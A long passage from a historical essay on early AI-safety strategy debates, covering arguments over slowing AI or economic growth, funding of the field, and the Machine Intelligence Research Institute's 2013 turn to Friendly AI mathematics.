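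Christiano answered that most events that happen were unlikely beforehand, just as the winning lottery number was. He also didn't see why more researchers would make AI less safe, since nobody expects a dam to be less well understood because more engineers work on it. He argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world should therefore go through fewer wars before it reaches any given level of technology. When Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would help with AI, Christiano imagined somebody correctly choosing to delay running an AI.

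Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano came from their different views of the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected a fast one that started in a single place. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, so he gave more weight to how well the world as a whole was doing when AI arrived.

Another commenter, Kawoomba, pointed out that research is such a small part of the economy that the two can move in opposite directions. A cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. Kawoomba's point considerably weakens the essay's practical advice, since slowing the economy might easily speed up AI.

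Wei Dai, a regular contributor to Less Wrong, gave a different argument for slower economic growth. In his example, which uses invented numbers, unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while Friendly AI needs 2,000 and gets one. With no growth, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If work on both grows by 5 per cent a year, it is only about 36 years away.

In both cases researchers will have done 100 units of work on Friendly AI by then, a twentieth of what they need, because the ratio between the two kinds of work stays constant. Growth leaves fewer years for something to change that ratio. Yudkowsky thought that if anything did, it would probably be the movement of people worried about such risks, which was growing faster than the economy. If the movement increases its work on Friendly AI by 10 per cent a year, it finishes in about year 56, in time if the economy is stagnant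 but twenty years too late if it grows. If economic growth helps the movement too, and its work increases by 15 per cent a year, it finishes in about year 41, still a few years late.

The commenter owencb considered this the strongest argument that growth might be bad, and said it depends on how much faster the movement grows when the economy grows faster. He found the serial argument less convincing, because institutions such as peer review already help many people work on problems that look serial, and because a rich society may spend proportionally more on things with no quick payoff, such as safety research.

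By the end of the discussion, both Dai and Yudkowsky were less sure that slower growth was good. People were still arguing about it in 2019, when a commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth*, a formal model of the subject, brought up both men's arguments. The model's graphs covered hundreds of years, and he noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred, which should matter most to anyone who expects AGI within a century.

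Christiano's point about war and Kawoomba's about research are objections to slowing the economy. They are much weaker objections to slowing AI research alone, because that would leave trade and education mostly unchanged. One commenter asked whether there was a way to take resources away from unfriendly AI without reducing growth, which is close to asking how to slow AI.

### Tomasik's list

Tomasik came closer to answering that question in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), which he revised until 2015. He mainly wants to reduce suffering, and he thinks a future full of AI could contain a great deal of it. He named two technologies that were probably bad to speed up.

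Tomasik mostly followed Bostrom on computer hardware. Faster hardware favours brute-force designs. It also makes AGI cheaper to build, so more groups can join the race, including extreme ones. Tomasik wasn't sure that brute force was a drawback, because a detailed simulation of a human brain is a brute-force AI and might be easier to control than a more elegant design.

The other was artificial consciousness. Tomasik wanted people to become wiser and more humane before anyone could, for example, sell violent video games with conscious enemies. Steve Grand, who was trying to build simple artificial creatures with imaginations, defended his work as a way to make people ask what consciousness is. Tomasik replied that there was already enough technical work to keep philosophers busy. He distrusted the general argument for advancing a risky technology so that others will take it seriously, because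 it can justify going faster as easily as caution can justify going slower.

He thought most people had reason to want more time for reflection, whatever their values. A team in an arms race has to build whatever wins, even if the result is far from what its members want and ignores everyone else's wishes. With more time, the competitors could agree on something they all preferred. He imagined people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they came close to building AGI. Their institutions would have improved quickly too, but he didn't think this could have made up for the missing centuries.

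He noticed exceptions. He opposes building shelters to help humanity survive a disaster, because the survivors might spread suffering through space. If ten people favour shelters and one opposes them, and better education multiplies both groups by a hundred, the majority for shelters grows from 9 to 900, which leaves him worse off.

Tomasik also considered what would happen if one country slowed down alone, which Yudkowsky and colleagues had not. If the United States slowed its technology and China didn't, China might have more influence over the future, which he thought could be slightly worse. He guessed that this mattered much less than how fast technology advanced worldwide. He also observed that the United States usually set the pace in military technology, so other countries might feel less pressure to keep up if it slowed down. He offered no other evidence, but if he was right, competition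 is a weaker objection to restraint than the 2010 paper suggests.

Yet Tomasik didn't call for a campaign either. He recommended the Institute's research, the liberal arts and better institutions for cooperation. He hoped his conclusions would influence smaller choices too, such as whether to encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering.

### Three reasons not to campaign

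People who declined to campaign against fast AI could have held any of three positions, and different evidence would count against each.

One possible reason not to campaign was a belief that slowing AI was undesirable. Most AI researchers presumably believed this, since they expected large benefits and no catastrophe. Among those who did worry about catastrophe, Bostrom came closest to this view in 2002, when he wanted superintelligence early as a defence against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that AI should come before nanotechnology, but only if it was Friendly. Christiano thought slower economic growth would do more harm than good, which isn't the same as opposing a slowdown in AI.

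They could think that slowing AI was desirable but infeasible, as Yudkowsky did for most of the period. He wanted more time but thought a halt impossible and a slowdown very difficult. His 2010 co-authors at least agreed that a treaty would be hard to enforce. Anyone with this view should reconsider if governments start to take the danger seriously, or if AGI turns out to need equipment that inspectors can find.

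They could also think that slowing AI a little was possible but a poor use of effort. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the economy, expecting any attempt to slow it to have very little effect. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* applied this reasoning to AI itself, arguing that because so few people worked on Friendly AI, a little more money or talent for them should matter more than a fairly large change in the speed of all other AI research.

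Tomasik's position is less clear. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wrote that faster technology might do more harm than good, but he didn't say whether a campaign to slow it would succeed or be worth the effort.

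## Why add to a small field rather than hinder a large one?

In 2010 only a handful of people worked on AI safety, while thousands worked on AI. Supporters of differential intellectual progress saw this as a reason to spend their time and money on safety research. Gaining or losing a few people makes a big difference to a tiny field but hardly affects a huge one.

### Ten more researchers

The argument relies on diminishing returns, where each extra person or dollar achieves less than the one before. Research often works like this because the first researchers solve the easiest and most promising problems. If so, an extra person achieves the most in a neglected field.

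A common model has progress grow with the logarithm of effort:

*P* = *k* ln *n*

If a field has *n* researchers, one more adds about *k*/*n*, where *k* is a constant, so the hundredth researcher adds about a tenth as much as the tenth. Doubling the field adds the same amount whether it grows from 10 to 20 researchers or from 10,000 to 20,000.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, and that *k* is the same for both. Ten more safety researchers double their field and add about 0.69*k*. Ten more capabilities researchers enlarge theirs by 0.1 per cent and add about 0.001*k*, roughly 700 times less. Persuading ten capabilities researchers to quit subtracts about the same amount. To match the effect of doubling the safety field, a campaign would have to persuade half of all capabilities researchers to quit, which is 5,000 people, or 500 for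 each new safety researcher.

The conclusion is similar even without diminishing returns, because in a race between safety and capabilities research, doubling the speed of safety research helps exactly as much as halving the speed of capabilities research.

The logarithmic model can't be right for very small fields, since it implies that a lone researcher achieves nothing. AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, found that universities sometimes get increasing returns as they produce more research. The same could happen in a field of ten, where an eleventh person might be the first able to check a colleague's proofs. Adding people would still be a good idea, but the first few might achieve little until others joined them.

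### How small was the field?

According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the world spent about $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI. Spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Even at the end of 2016, the largest technical group, MIRI, had only seven research fellows. These figures cover only projects that people in the field considered AI safety work, so they leave out ordinary computer science that might prove useful for safety, such as methods for verifying software.

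Jonah Sinick and a co-author at MIRI tried to measure the rest of AI in January 2014. Microsoft's database of academic papers listed about 260,000 authors in AI, though many had probably written only a paper or two. A professional society for one part of the field had about 7,000 members. They estimated that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave AI research roughly $56 million in 2011, assuming that AI received a third of a larger budget. They hadn't yet looked at military funding, companies or other countries.

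Companies probably spent much more. The *Presentation on AI Risk Status* by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that works on risks to humanity, describes most AI funding as private and hard to tally. In January 2014 Google paid over $400 million for DeepMind, a single AI company in London. That sum would have paid for more than 200 years of safety research at the 2014 rate.

An extra $1 million would therefore have increased safety spending by 57 per cent in 2014, but the NSF's spending on AI by less than 2 per cent. In 2016 it would have increased safety spending by only 15 per cent. The argument from neglectedness was still strong, but it was much weaker than it had been two years earlier because people had acted on it.

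Some people who hoped to build AGI also doubted that more money would help them much. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a questionnaire that 21 people answered at a 2009 conference on AGI. When the organisers asked them to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion on some forms, because of a typing error), their predicted dates moved by only a few years. These were guesses by enthusiasts, and the result doesn't clearly favour safety research over restraint. If AI was short of ideas rather than money, donors couldn't do much harm by funding it, but campaigners also couldn't slow it much by cutting its funding.

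### Lives per dollar

In *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a 2011 Less Wrong post, a couple of participants at a rationality workshop estimated how much good a dollar could do. In their model, one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, has the insight that leads to AGI, and humanity survives only if that researcher takes safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10 per cent and guessed that a hundred good papers in the right journals, at $100,000 each, would persuade 30 per cent of researchers to take safety seriously. Spending that $10 million would then lower the risk by 3 percentage points, or 3 in a billion per dollar.

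They reported that this came to a little over two lives per dollar, counting only the 7 billion people then alive, though their inputs give 21. Even the lower figure made them suspicious of the model, but they couldn't find anything in it that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. They thought safety work would be an extraordinarily good deal unless the model was that far off.

Yudkowsky thought the model was wrong in a more basic way, because worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher how to build a Friendly AI. At best, such a researcher would give up, and then the next one would build the dangerous AI instead. Persuading academics gained time, he wrote, "and not very much of that".

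That depends on how many people stop working on AI. Suppose the 30 per cent whom the papers persuade all stop. As in the earlier example of a 30 per cent cut, an AGI due in 30 years would arrive about 13 years late, and $10 million would be a very low price for that delay. But the assumption that they would stop is weak. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is easy to get people to look concerned, and much harder to get them to abandon an exciting idea. Another commenter added that careful projects tend to be slower, so careless ones are more likely to finish first anyway.

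A third commenter thought the main benefit of persuading AI researchers was that some of them would start working on safety. In the example with 10 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, one person switching to safety shrinks the capabilities field by 0.01 per cent and enlarges the safety field by 10 per cent. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the safety work they take up. This is probably the best argument for recruiting capabilities researchers rather than trying to slow their work, as long as the recruits are good at safety research.

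### A price list for donors

Muehlhauser, by then the head of the Singularity Institute, published a series of short posts between 25 May and 6 June 2012 on what donors could pay for. He collected them under the title *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. Some had detailed prices:

| Project | Price |
|---|---|
| An online encyclopedia of AI risk with over 100 articles | $462,000 over two years |
| A paper on decision theory by an outside philosopher | $20,000 |
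| A ten-page introduction to a topic such as Friendly AI | $5,000 and 80 hours of the main author's time |
| A translation of such an introduction | $2,000 |

*A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* estimated that the encyclopedia would cost $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers, $48,000 for staff time and $30,000 for design and hosting. The total, $462,000, was about half of what the Institute took in during 2010. Muehlhauser argued that most research on AI risk existed only in the heads and private documents of a few people, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Anyone new to the subject had to read hundreds of articles and then spend dozens of hours talking to those people. One of the articles he planned for the encyclopedia was on regulation.

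Sotala objected that almost any project sounds attractive when described on its own, and that donors need to know whether it is the most useful one. Muehlhauser agreed and promised to describe some alternatives. But he only gave prices for articles and papers, such as $20,000 for a paper on decision theory, and didn't estimate how much any of them would lower the risk.

The largest project, assembling a Friendly AI team, had no price. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser wanted mathematicians who could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and who were also altruistic, trustworthy, unusually rational and committed enough to turn down a job at Google. He suspected that almost no such people existed, so the Institute would have to find people with the mathematical ability, train them in the other qualities and give the best a three-month trial.

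Doubling the money in a tiny field doesn't double its research if there is nobody to hire, which was a problem for the argument from neglectedness. In early 2011 the Institute told GiveWell that it had no immediate plans for more funding, although a Friendly AI project might one day cost several million dollars a year. A commenter on Muehlhauser's series doubted that the Institute's managers could handle more than twice their current budget. Returns could also diminish quickly within a small field, which is why MIRI decided in mid-2014 to put less effort into interviewing experts. It published 54 interviews that year, but had begun nearly all of them by early 2014.

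### GiveWell's review of 2015

GiveWell declined to recommend donating to the Institute in 2010, but by 2015 it took a more favourable view of the field. Its Open Philanthropy Project, which later became a separate organisation, chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress extra effort could make). GiveWell's preliminary review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), covers all three criteria.

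GiveWell thought the risks from AI were highly uncertain but plausible, and that the stakes were high enough to justify preparing. Its staff had looked for good arguments against preparing, partly by talking to senior computer scientists, and found most of the arguments unconvincing. They also thought that governments might misuse AI, for example to plan wars or control their own people, and that this could matter as much as losing control of it. They noticed that MIRI and FHI had focused less on misuse, which made it more neglected than the rest of an already neglected field.

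They could easily show that the field was small. MIRI's income in 2014 was $1.2 million, FHI's budget was about $1 million, and the other three organisations on their list were new. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had just given FLI $10 million to distribute as research grants, several times what the whole field had spent the year before. Very few people working on safety were experts in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

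Tractability was harder to judge. Musk's gift had attracted over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, so willing researchers no longer seemed to be in short supply. But academics apply for many grants, so the applications didn't show that the research would work. GiveWell's main evidence was that its two advisers on the subject, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, found it plausible that some of the proposed research would reduce the risk. They suggested, for instance, getting AI systems to learn what people value, to recognise when they are likely to be wrong, and to make decisions that people can understand. GiveWell worried that later researchers might do the important work anyway once the danger was closer, which would make early work redundant. But a research field takes years to build, which is a reason to start early.

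GiveWell thought a funder could support technical research, studies of law, ethics, economics and policy, and education. It did not include campaigning for restrictions, because the risks and policy options were so poorly understood that "advocating for regulation would be premature". Its staff also guessed that technical research would make regulation less likely, since people would see less need for regulation if computer scientists were visibly dealing with the problem. They saw this as a reason to fund the research, though it would have been a drawback to anyone who wanted to slow AI down.

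### Slowing AI was neglected too

None of the five organisations on GiveWell's list existed to slow AI down. If neglectedness were reason enough to choose a cause, the first few people to campaign for a slowdown should have expected to do even more good than the next few safety researchers.

A law affects everyone in a country, and so does a shortage of an essential part, such as a special kind of computer chip. Campaigners who got such a law could be outnumbered by the researchers it affected. The argument from marginal effect leaves this out because it compares adding ten safety researchers with removing ten capabilities researchers, which is the right comparison if campaigners persuade people to quit one at a time.

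Suppose ten people can either do safety research or campaign to slow AI. Research would double the safety field, but this helps only if they pick the right problems, which has probability *q*. Campaigning would probably fail, but with probability *p* it would lead to a law that halves the speed of capabilities research. Doubling safety research and halving capabilities research have the same effect on the race between the two, so campaigning is better if *p* is greater than *q*. The size of the AI field matters only indirectly, because a large, rich industry is better at resisting laws.

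GiveWell didn't quantify either probability. Yudkowsky seems to have thought both were small, since he considered political movements very likely to fail and Friendly AI extremely difficult. His preference for research therefore depended on judging it less hopeless, which he couldn't do just by comparing the number of people in each field.

The value of *q* depends on what the researchers work on. If the existing ten work on problems that turn out not to matter, doubling their number achieves nothing. This was a real possibility, because MIRI's research in 2014 was mostly mathematics, logic and philosophy, with little emphasis on deep learning, as AI Impacts notes. People disagreed about whether anyone could choose the right problems so early.

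Two of Muehlhauser's examples show the difference between removing one person from a field and changing the rules for everyone in it. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* describes the Institute's ongoing study of scientists who had become worried about their work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before the end of the Second World War, and his colleagues built the atomic bomb without him. The biochemist Paul Berg joined a moratorium on recombinant DNA, which splices genes from different organisms, when nobody yet knew how dangerous it was. A moratorium can slow a field far more than any one resignation, even if only a few people start it.

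Muehlhauser wanted to learn what makes scientists act on such worries. One commenter suggested using propaganda to get competitors to slow down, but doubted it would work, since organisations listen to their customers more than to their competitors. He thought appealing to the public was a more obvious approach. Another asked whether hostile public opinion would just drive the research underground.

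Sinick and his co-author had a gentler kind of influence in mind. If a few funders or research groups dominated AI, they might be "leverage points" for getting the whole field to care more about long-term consequences. The database they used listed over 7,000 organisations doing AI research, which suggests that no single group could speak for the field, though perhaps only a few were near the frontier. One person could still sometimes get a promise from a large company. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale to Google, although an ethics board doesn't slow AI research by itself.

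Defenders of the strategy could reply that a moratorium needs scientists who already believe AI is dangerous. Most AI researchers didn't, and a few outsiders with a poor academic reputation were unlikely to convince them by campaigning. Good safety papers might convince some of them, and would be useful even if nobody ever agreed to slow down. On this view, safety research was also the first step towards any later attempt to slow AI.

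That reply is plausible, but it understates the downside of waiting. By 2014 companies were paying hundreds of millions of dollars for AI laboratories, and the more they invested, the harder they would fight any attempt to slow them down.

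## What did the Singularity Institute do with the idea?

The Singularity Institute had chosen most of its projects before Muehlhauser and Salamon named differential intellectual progress in 2012. Its staff proposed research programmes in 2010 and wrote a strategic plan in 2011. In 2013 they gave up most of their public outreach to concentrate on mathematics.

### Four programmes to seed

Having dismissed a treaty as too hard to enforce, Yudkowsky and colleagues ended their 2010 paper with four research programmes that they hoped other people would take up:

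- **Friendly AI.** Computer scientists would look for designs that can rewrite themselves and still keep their goals. They could start from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and make it gradually more realistic.
- **Stable brain emulations.** Neuroscientists would study how to copy the brains of particular people, whose motives are known, into software. Other researchers would work out how to stop the copies from evolving in dangerous directions, and what laws they should live under.
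- **Models of AI risk.** Researchers would use economics, game theory and computer security to predict how AI might grow, which would help funders decide where to put their money.
- **Better institutions.** This covered forecasting, risk analysis, ways of combining expert opinions, and international cooperation to avoid an arms race.

Better forecasting isn't a technology, so the Institute had already gone beyond Bostrom's principle. The broader 2012 definition fits the 2010 list well, and Salamon helped write both.

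The paper predicted that learning how to reduce the risk would become easier as advanced AI came closer. It treated this as a reason to begin with work that later researchers could build on, rather than wait.

The Institute did little of this research itself. From 2006 until early 2013 it put most of its effort into outreach, as Muehlhauser acknowledged in MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

### Twenty goals

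The announcement of the next year's plan, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, particularly credits Louie Helm and Muehlhauser, who had both arrived as interns that April. Muehlhauser soon became executive director.

The Singularity Institute's plan had twenty goals under three core strategies. Four goals were about solving research problems, nine about attracting people and money, and seven about running the organisation better. The last group included getting lines of credit, because the Institute sometimes ran short of cash when it had to make payroll or rent a hall.

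None of the twenty goals was to slow AI down or to influence governments. Staff would visit universities to look for researchers. They had no plans to ask AI companies for restraint, and the only corporations they intended to approach were possible sponsors for the Singularity Summit.

Even the research plans were modest unless donations grew. On its existing income, the Institute would add four to eight unpaid or loosely attached research associates, redesign its website and organise its volunteers, while Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and then return to Friendly AI. Two new full-time researchers, the summer programme and the prizes depended on raising another $500,000 a year. Although the plan put Friendly AI first, Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, was writing for a general audience. His colleagues defended this as a way to recruit, since the books might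 reach people with the technical ability the Institute needed.

A year later, Muehlhauser reviewed the goals one by one in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012). The Institute had recruited half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, and it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. It had also launched the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation to teach clear thinking. Muehlhauser thought the launch was perhaps the year's most impressive achievement, but it had taken so much work that the Institute was behind on other things.

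One of those was estimating how large the risk from AI was. "Alas, we haven't done much of this," Muehlhauser wrote. He had never expected to solve problems in Friendly AI theory by the end of 2012. Fundraising was difficult, and one donor had not given a promised $46,000. The Institute's supporters were anxious for it to do less movement-building and more Friendly AI research, and Muehlhauser said he had been fighting for the same change since he became director.

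### Twenty-five questions

Between the plan and the turn to mathematics, Muehlhauser tried to get people to work out a strategy in public. His 2011 essay "So You Want to Save the World" collected open problems about how to design a safe AI, what goals to give it, and what people should do in the meantime. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series he began on Less Wrong in March 2012, repeated thirteen questions about strategy from the essay. They included:

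- How can anyone predict technological development?
- Which kinds of differential technological development should people encourage, and how?
- Which problems are safe to discuss in public?
- What would make an AI arms race less likely?
- How should people worried about AI deal with governments and companies?

Muehlhauser thought Bostrom's principle had some obvious applications, such as slowing technologies that threaten human existence. He wrote this a few months after the Institute published a plan with no goal of slowing anything, and he didn't explain how anyone might slow AI. He also left open whether to start research at once or first spend seven years improving people's thinking and raising money, then hire researchers.

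The series added twelve questions from a two-day workshop that the Institute held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. Some were odd, such as whether researchers could work on Friendly AI from a floating settlement at sea. One came very close to asking about a slowdown. It asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly. A reader with ties to FHI gave the one-word answer "Very" to that question and also answered nearly all the others.

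One reader thought that attempts to stop people building dangerous AIs were unlikely to succeed, and wanted to persuade AGI projects to build oracles, which only answer questions. Another reader worried that safety guidelines for oracles might make it harder to argue against building AGI at all. The first reader replied that just getting AGI researchers to admit there might be a safety problem was over 90 per cent of the battle.

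The workshop's participants did reach a provisional answer on whether people should speed up brain emulation, one of the four programmes of 2010. A copied human might be a more trustworthy researcher than an AI, but the neuroscience needed to copy a brain could first help somebody build a dangerous AI that merely borrows the brain's methods. Their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation, and the deciding reason was that work on it would also tend to bring superhuman AI closer. Salamon and Muehlhauser, who wrote up the workshop, warned that their method of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

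A reader asked whether the same argument meant humanity shouldn't speed up ordinary AI research either. Muehlhauser agreed that it did, and called this a key part of the recommended differential progress. The Institute could still follow this advice without trying to slow AI, simply by not doing capabilities research.

### Why the series stopped

Muehlhauser published four more parts of *AI Risk and Opportunity* in less than three weeks. One described what people had done about AI risk so far, and another gave a timeline of early arguments. The third, *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered*, asked readers to suggest more questions and to pick the three to five that looked easiest to make progress on. The fourth, published on 7 April 2012, discussed a probability tree as a possible method for analysing strategy, and the series stopped there.

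He gave one reason that July, when he wrote that he would have liked the money to hire somebody to continue it. His comments the following year suggest that money was not the only problem. Staff meetings about strategy kept returning to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years but nobody had written down. Muehlhauser had paid people to interview the two men and write up the results, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself, and he was busy running the Institute.

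Other papers took up some of the questions separately. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote about the economics of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser thought the paper set up the problem and showed what a much larger research effort would involve, but contained no new strategic insight. "Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, modelled an AI arms race. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists it among that year's strategic and expository work, along with a paper by Fallenstein and Mennen on how to predict AGI from very little knowledge.

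### The turn of 2013

By early 2013 the Singularity Institute had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had handed over both its rationality training and the Singularity Summit. It had sold the Summit to Singularity University and, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), set aside most of the money for Friendly AI researchers. When *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* came out, a reader had asked why the Institute planned to hand over rationality training but not the Summit if it wanted to focus on Friendly AI.

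The staff spent dozens of hours on planning between January and March, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. They decided to do less outreach and to make the mathematics of Friendly AI their main research. MIRI (2013) doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and pointed out that FHI in Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge had university prestige that it could not match. Explaining the basic arguments again also seemed less useful because Bostrom's book was on the way.

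The decision to give strategy research only a minority of the research budget was less obvious, because the staff still thought good strategy research was very valuable. They had three reasons for preferring mathematics:

1. Strategy research was hard to buy. Few people knew enough to contribute, and it was difficult for others to catch up when so little of the earlier thinking was on paper.
2. MIRI was unusually good at Friendly AI research, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop its technical side.
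3. Academics took an interest in mathematics more readily. A strategy paper asks them to accept several disputed assumptions about AI, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring why MIRI wants it solved. Within hours of MIRI posting a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on it.

They passed over the philosophy of Friendly AI for similar reasons. They hoped eventually to turn its problems into mathematics, but nobody yet knew how to state a problem such as working out what people would value if they knew more.

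### What the mathematics was about

One of the main problems was the "Löbian obstacle". It concerns an AI that makes a change to itself only if it can prove the change safe. Suppose the AI does its proofs in a formal system *T* and wants to build a successor that will use *T* as well. It can't check every action the successor will ever take, so it would like to prove in advance that the successor's proofs are trustworthy. For every statement *P*, it needs to prove:

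If *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only if *T* can already prove *P*. An AI using *T* that could prove this for every *P* could therefore prove every *P*, including the false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. The AI can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can trust only one whose system is weaker still. This is a problem for an AI that might need to rewrite itself a million times without losing its goals.

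MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, dealt with a related difficulty. In a week, four people found a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to its own statements. This partly gets around Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that such a system can't define its own truth. Because the workshop went well, MIRI held five more in 2013.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
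| April | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible |
| July | 1 week | 8 | Self-reference, and reasoning about facts one hasn't had time to work out |
| September | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November, at FHI in Oxford | 1 week | 11 | As in July |
| December | 1 week | 13 | As in July |

MIRI had expected the smaller workshops to cost about $5,000 each. Muehlhauser at first preferred them to hiring because they were a cheap way to find out which problems people could make progress on and who was good at them. By the end of the year, MIRI had received 227 serious applications, and 23 applicants had attended. It expected to hire two participants in 2014.

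At the end of 2013 the organisation had just five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio, arguing that good administrators were easier to find than good researchers and could free researchers from fundraising and event planning.

He thought that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous thirteen years. That was easy to match, because the earlier work consisted of a few non-technical essays, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. Most of the 35 people who attended the workshops were students, recent graduates or independent researchers, and only three held faculty posts. Several of the senior researchers he approached complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

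The third argument for mathematics also looked weaker after that year. Muehlhauser still believed that people could work on the problems without caring about Friendly AI, but he found that those who didn't care made much less useful progress. Somebody writing for a mathematics journal could spend all day on a closely related question and produce nothing of value for Friendly AI. Outsiders had also done less independent work than he had hoped.

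The workshops brought in Nate Soares, who had used MIRI's list of recommended textbooks to improve his mathematics quickly enough to attend one in 2013. In 2014 he and his colleagues drew up a technical agenda to continue work on much the same problems. FLI thanked Soares and MIRI for the agenda in a research survey for grant applicants, and thanked Muehlhauser for a separate list of strategy projects.

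### Two explanations for one decision

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, along with Amodei and Steinhardt (MIRI 2014). The three visitors doubted that MIRI's research would be useful, and Karnofsky began by asking what MIRI was doing and why. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser supported the same policy for rather different reasons.

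Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be solving the problem of Friendly AI and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would bring together people who could solve all the theoretical problems, and find the money to pay them. He had never had much hope of making a reckless AGI project's AI safe by handing over results thirty years later, because the builders would have to design for safety from the start.

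Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI should make technical progress because nobody else would, but said this was only part of why he stopped focusing on strategy. He also expected that trying to solve the technical problems would teach him things about strategy that he could never learn "from a philosopher's chair". For example, he wanted to know how narrowly a Friendly AI project would have to avoid creating an AI that is almost Friendly, which might be worse than one that turns everything into paperclips.

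He also wanted the world's cleverest people to think about strategy, and believed that technical problems were more likely to attract them. He was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and getting some workshop participants to join. He could now leave rationality training, community-building and much of the strategy research to CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. That hadn't been possible for most of MIRI's history.

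Muehlhauser attributed the difference to Yudkowsky's greater confidence about how AI would develop. Their views of MIRI's chances reflect this. Muehlhauser told a critic that year that a non-profit looked very unlikely to build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. If the mathematics turned out to be irrelevant to real AI systems, Yudkowsky's case for MIRI's work would fail, but Muehlhauser might still have a community of clever people thinking about AI risk. Muehlhauser's case depended more on side benefits, which were slow to appear. When the same critic asked what the research had taught MIRI about strategy, he answered that it had taught them very little because they hadn't been doing it for long.

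### How much did the principle decide?

MIRI didn't mention differential progress when it gave its reasons in 2013 for preferring mathematics. The principle couldn't have settled the choice, because strategy research, outreach and the mathematics of Friendly AI are all supposed to reduce risk. To choose between them, the staff would have needed some idea of how much each one reduced it, and they had made little progress in estimating the risk at all. They based the decision on what they could afford, what they were good at and what other groups were already doing.

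The 2012 formula mostly described a policy the Institute already had. Yudkowsky had worked on Friendly AI since the Institute began, and donors had been asking for more of that work before the 2013 planning started. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the transition had been the goal for roughly a decade.

The idea probably had more influence on what the Institute avoided than on what it did. Participants in the 2011 workshop used this kind of reasoning when they advised against speeding up brain emulation, and MIRI's 2013 priorities didn't include emulation. But MIRI had no neuroscientists, which would be enough to explain the omission. The Institute had stopped funding AGI projects before Muehlhauser and Salamon published their chapter, so the chapter can't have been the reason, though the older idea behind it may have been.

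Muehlhauser had used the principle in 2011 to endorse slowing dangerous technologies, so it doesn't explain why slowing AI never became a goal. The 2013 strategy compared kinds of research and outreach but didn't include slowing AI as an option.

The argument that MIRI should do what it was best at also tended to reinforce itself, because an organisation that recruits mathematicians gets better at mathematics but not at politics. When MIRI turned to policy and public outreach a decade later, a reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could make it.

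## How did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a wider field take up the idea?

MIRI could concentrate on mathematics in 2013 partly because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford was already studying AI strategy. FHI's researchers tried to find important subjects early, show that progress on them was possible, and move on once other academics joined in. By 2010 they had come to think that human enhancement, the subject of many of their early papers, would matter much less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes.

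### From human enhancement to AI

In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference specifically about AI. The participants saw an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. Sandberg dates the institute's turn to AI from this conference.

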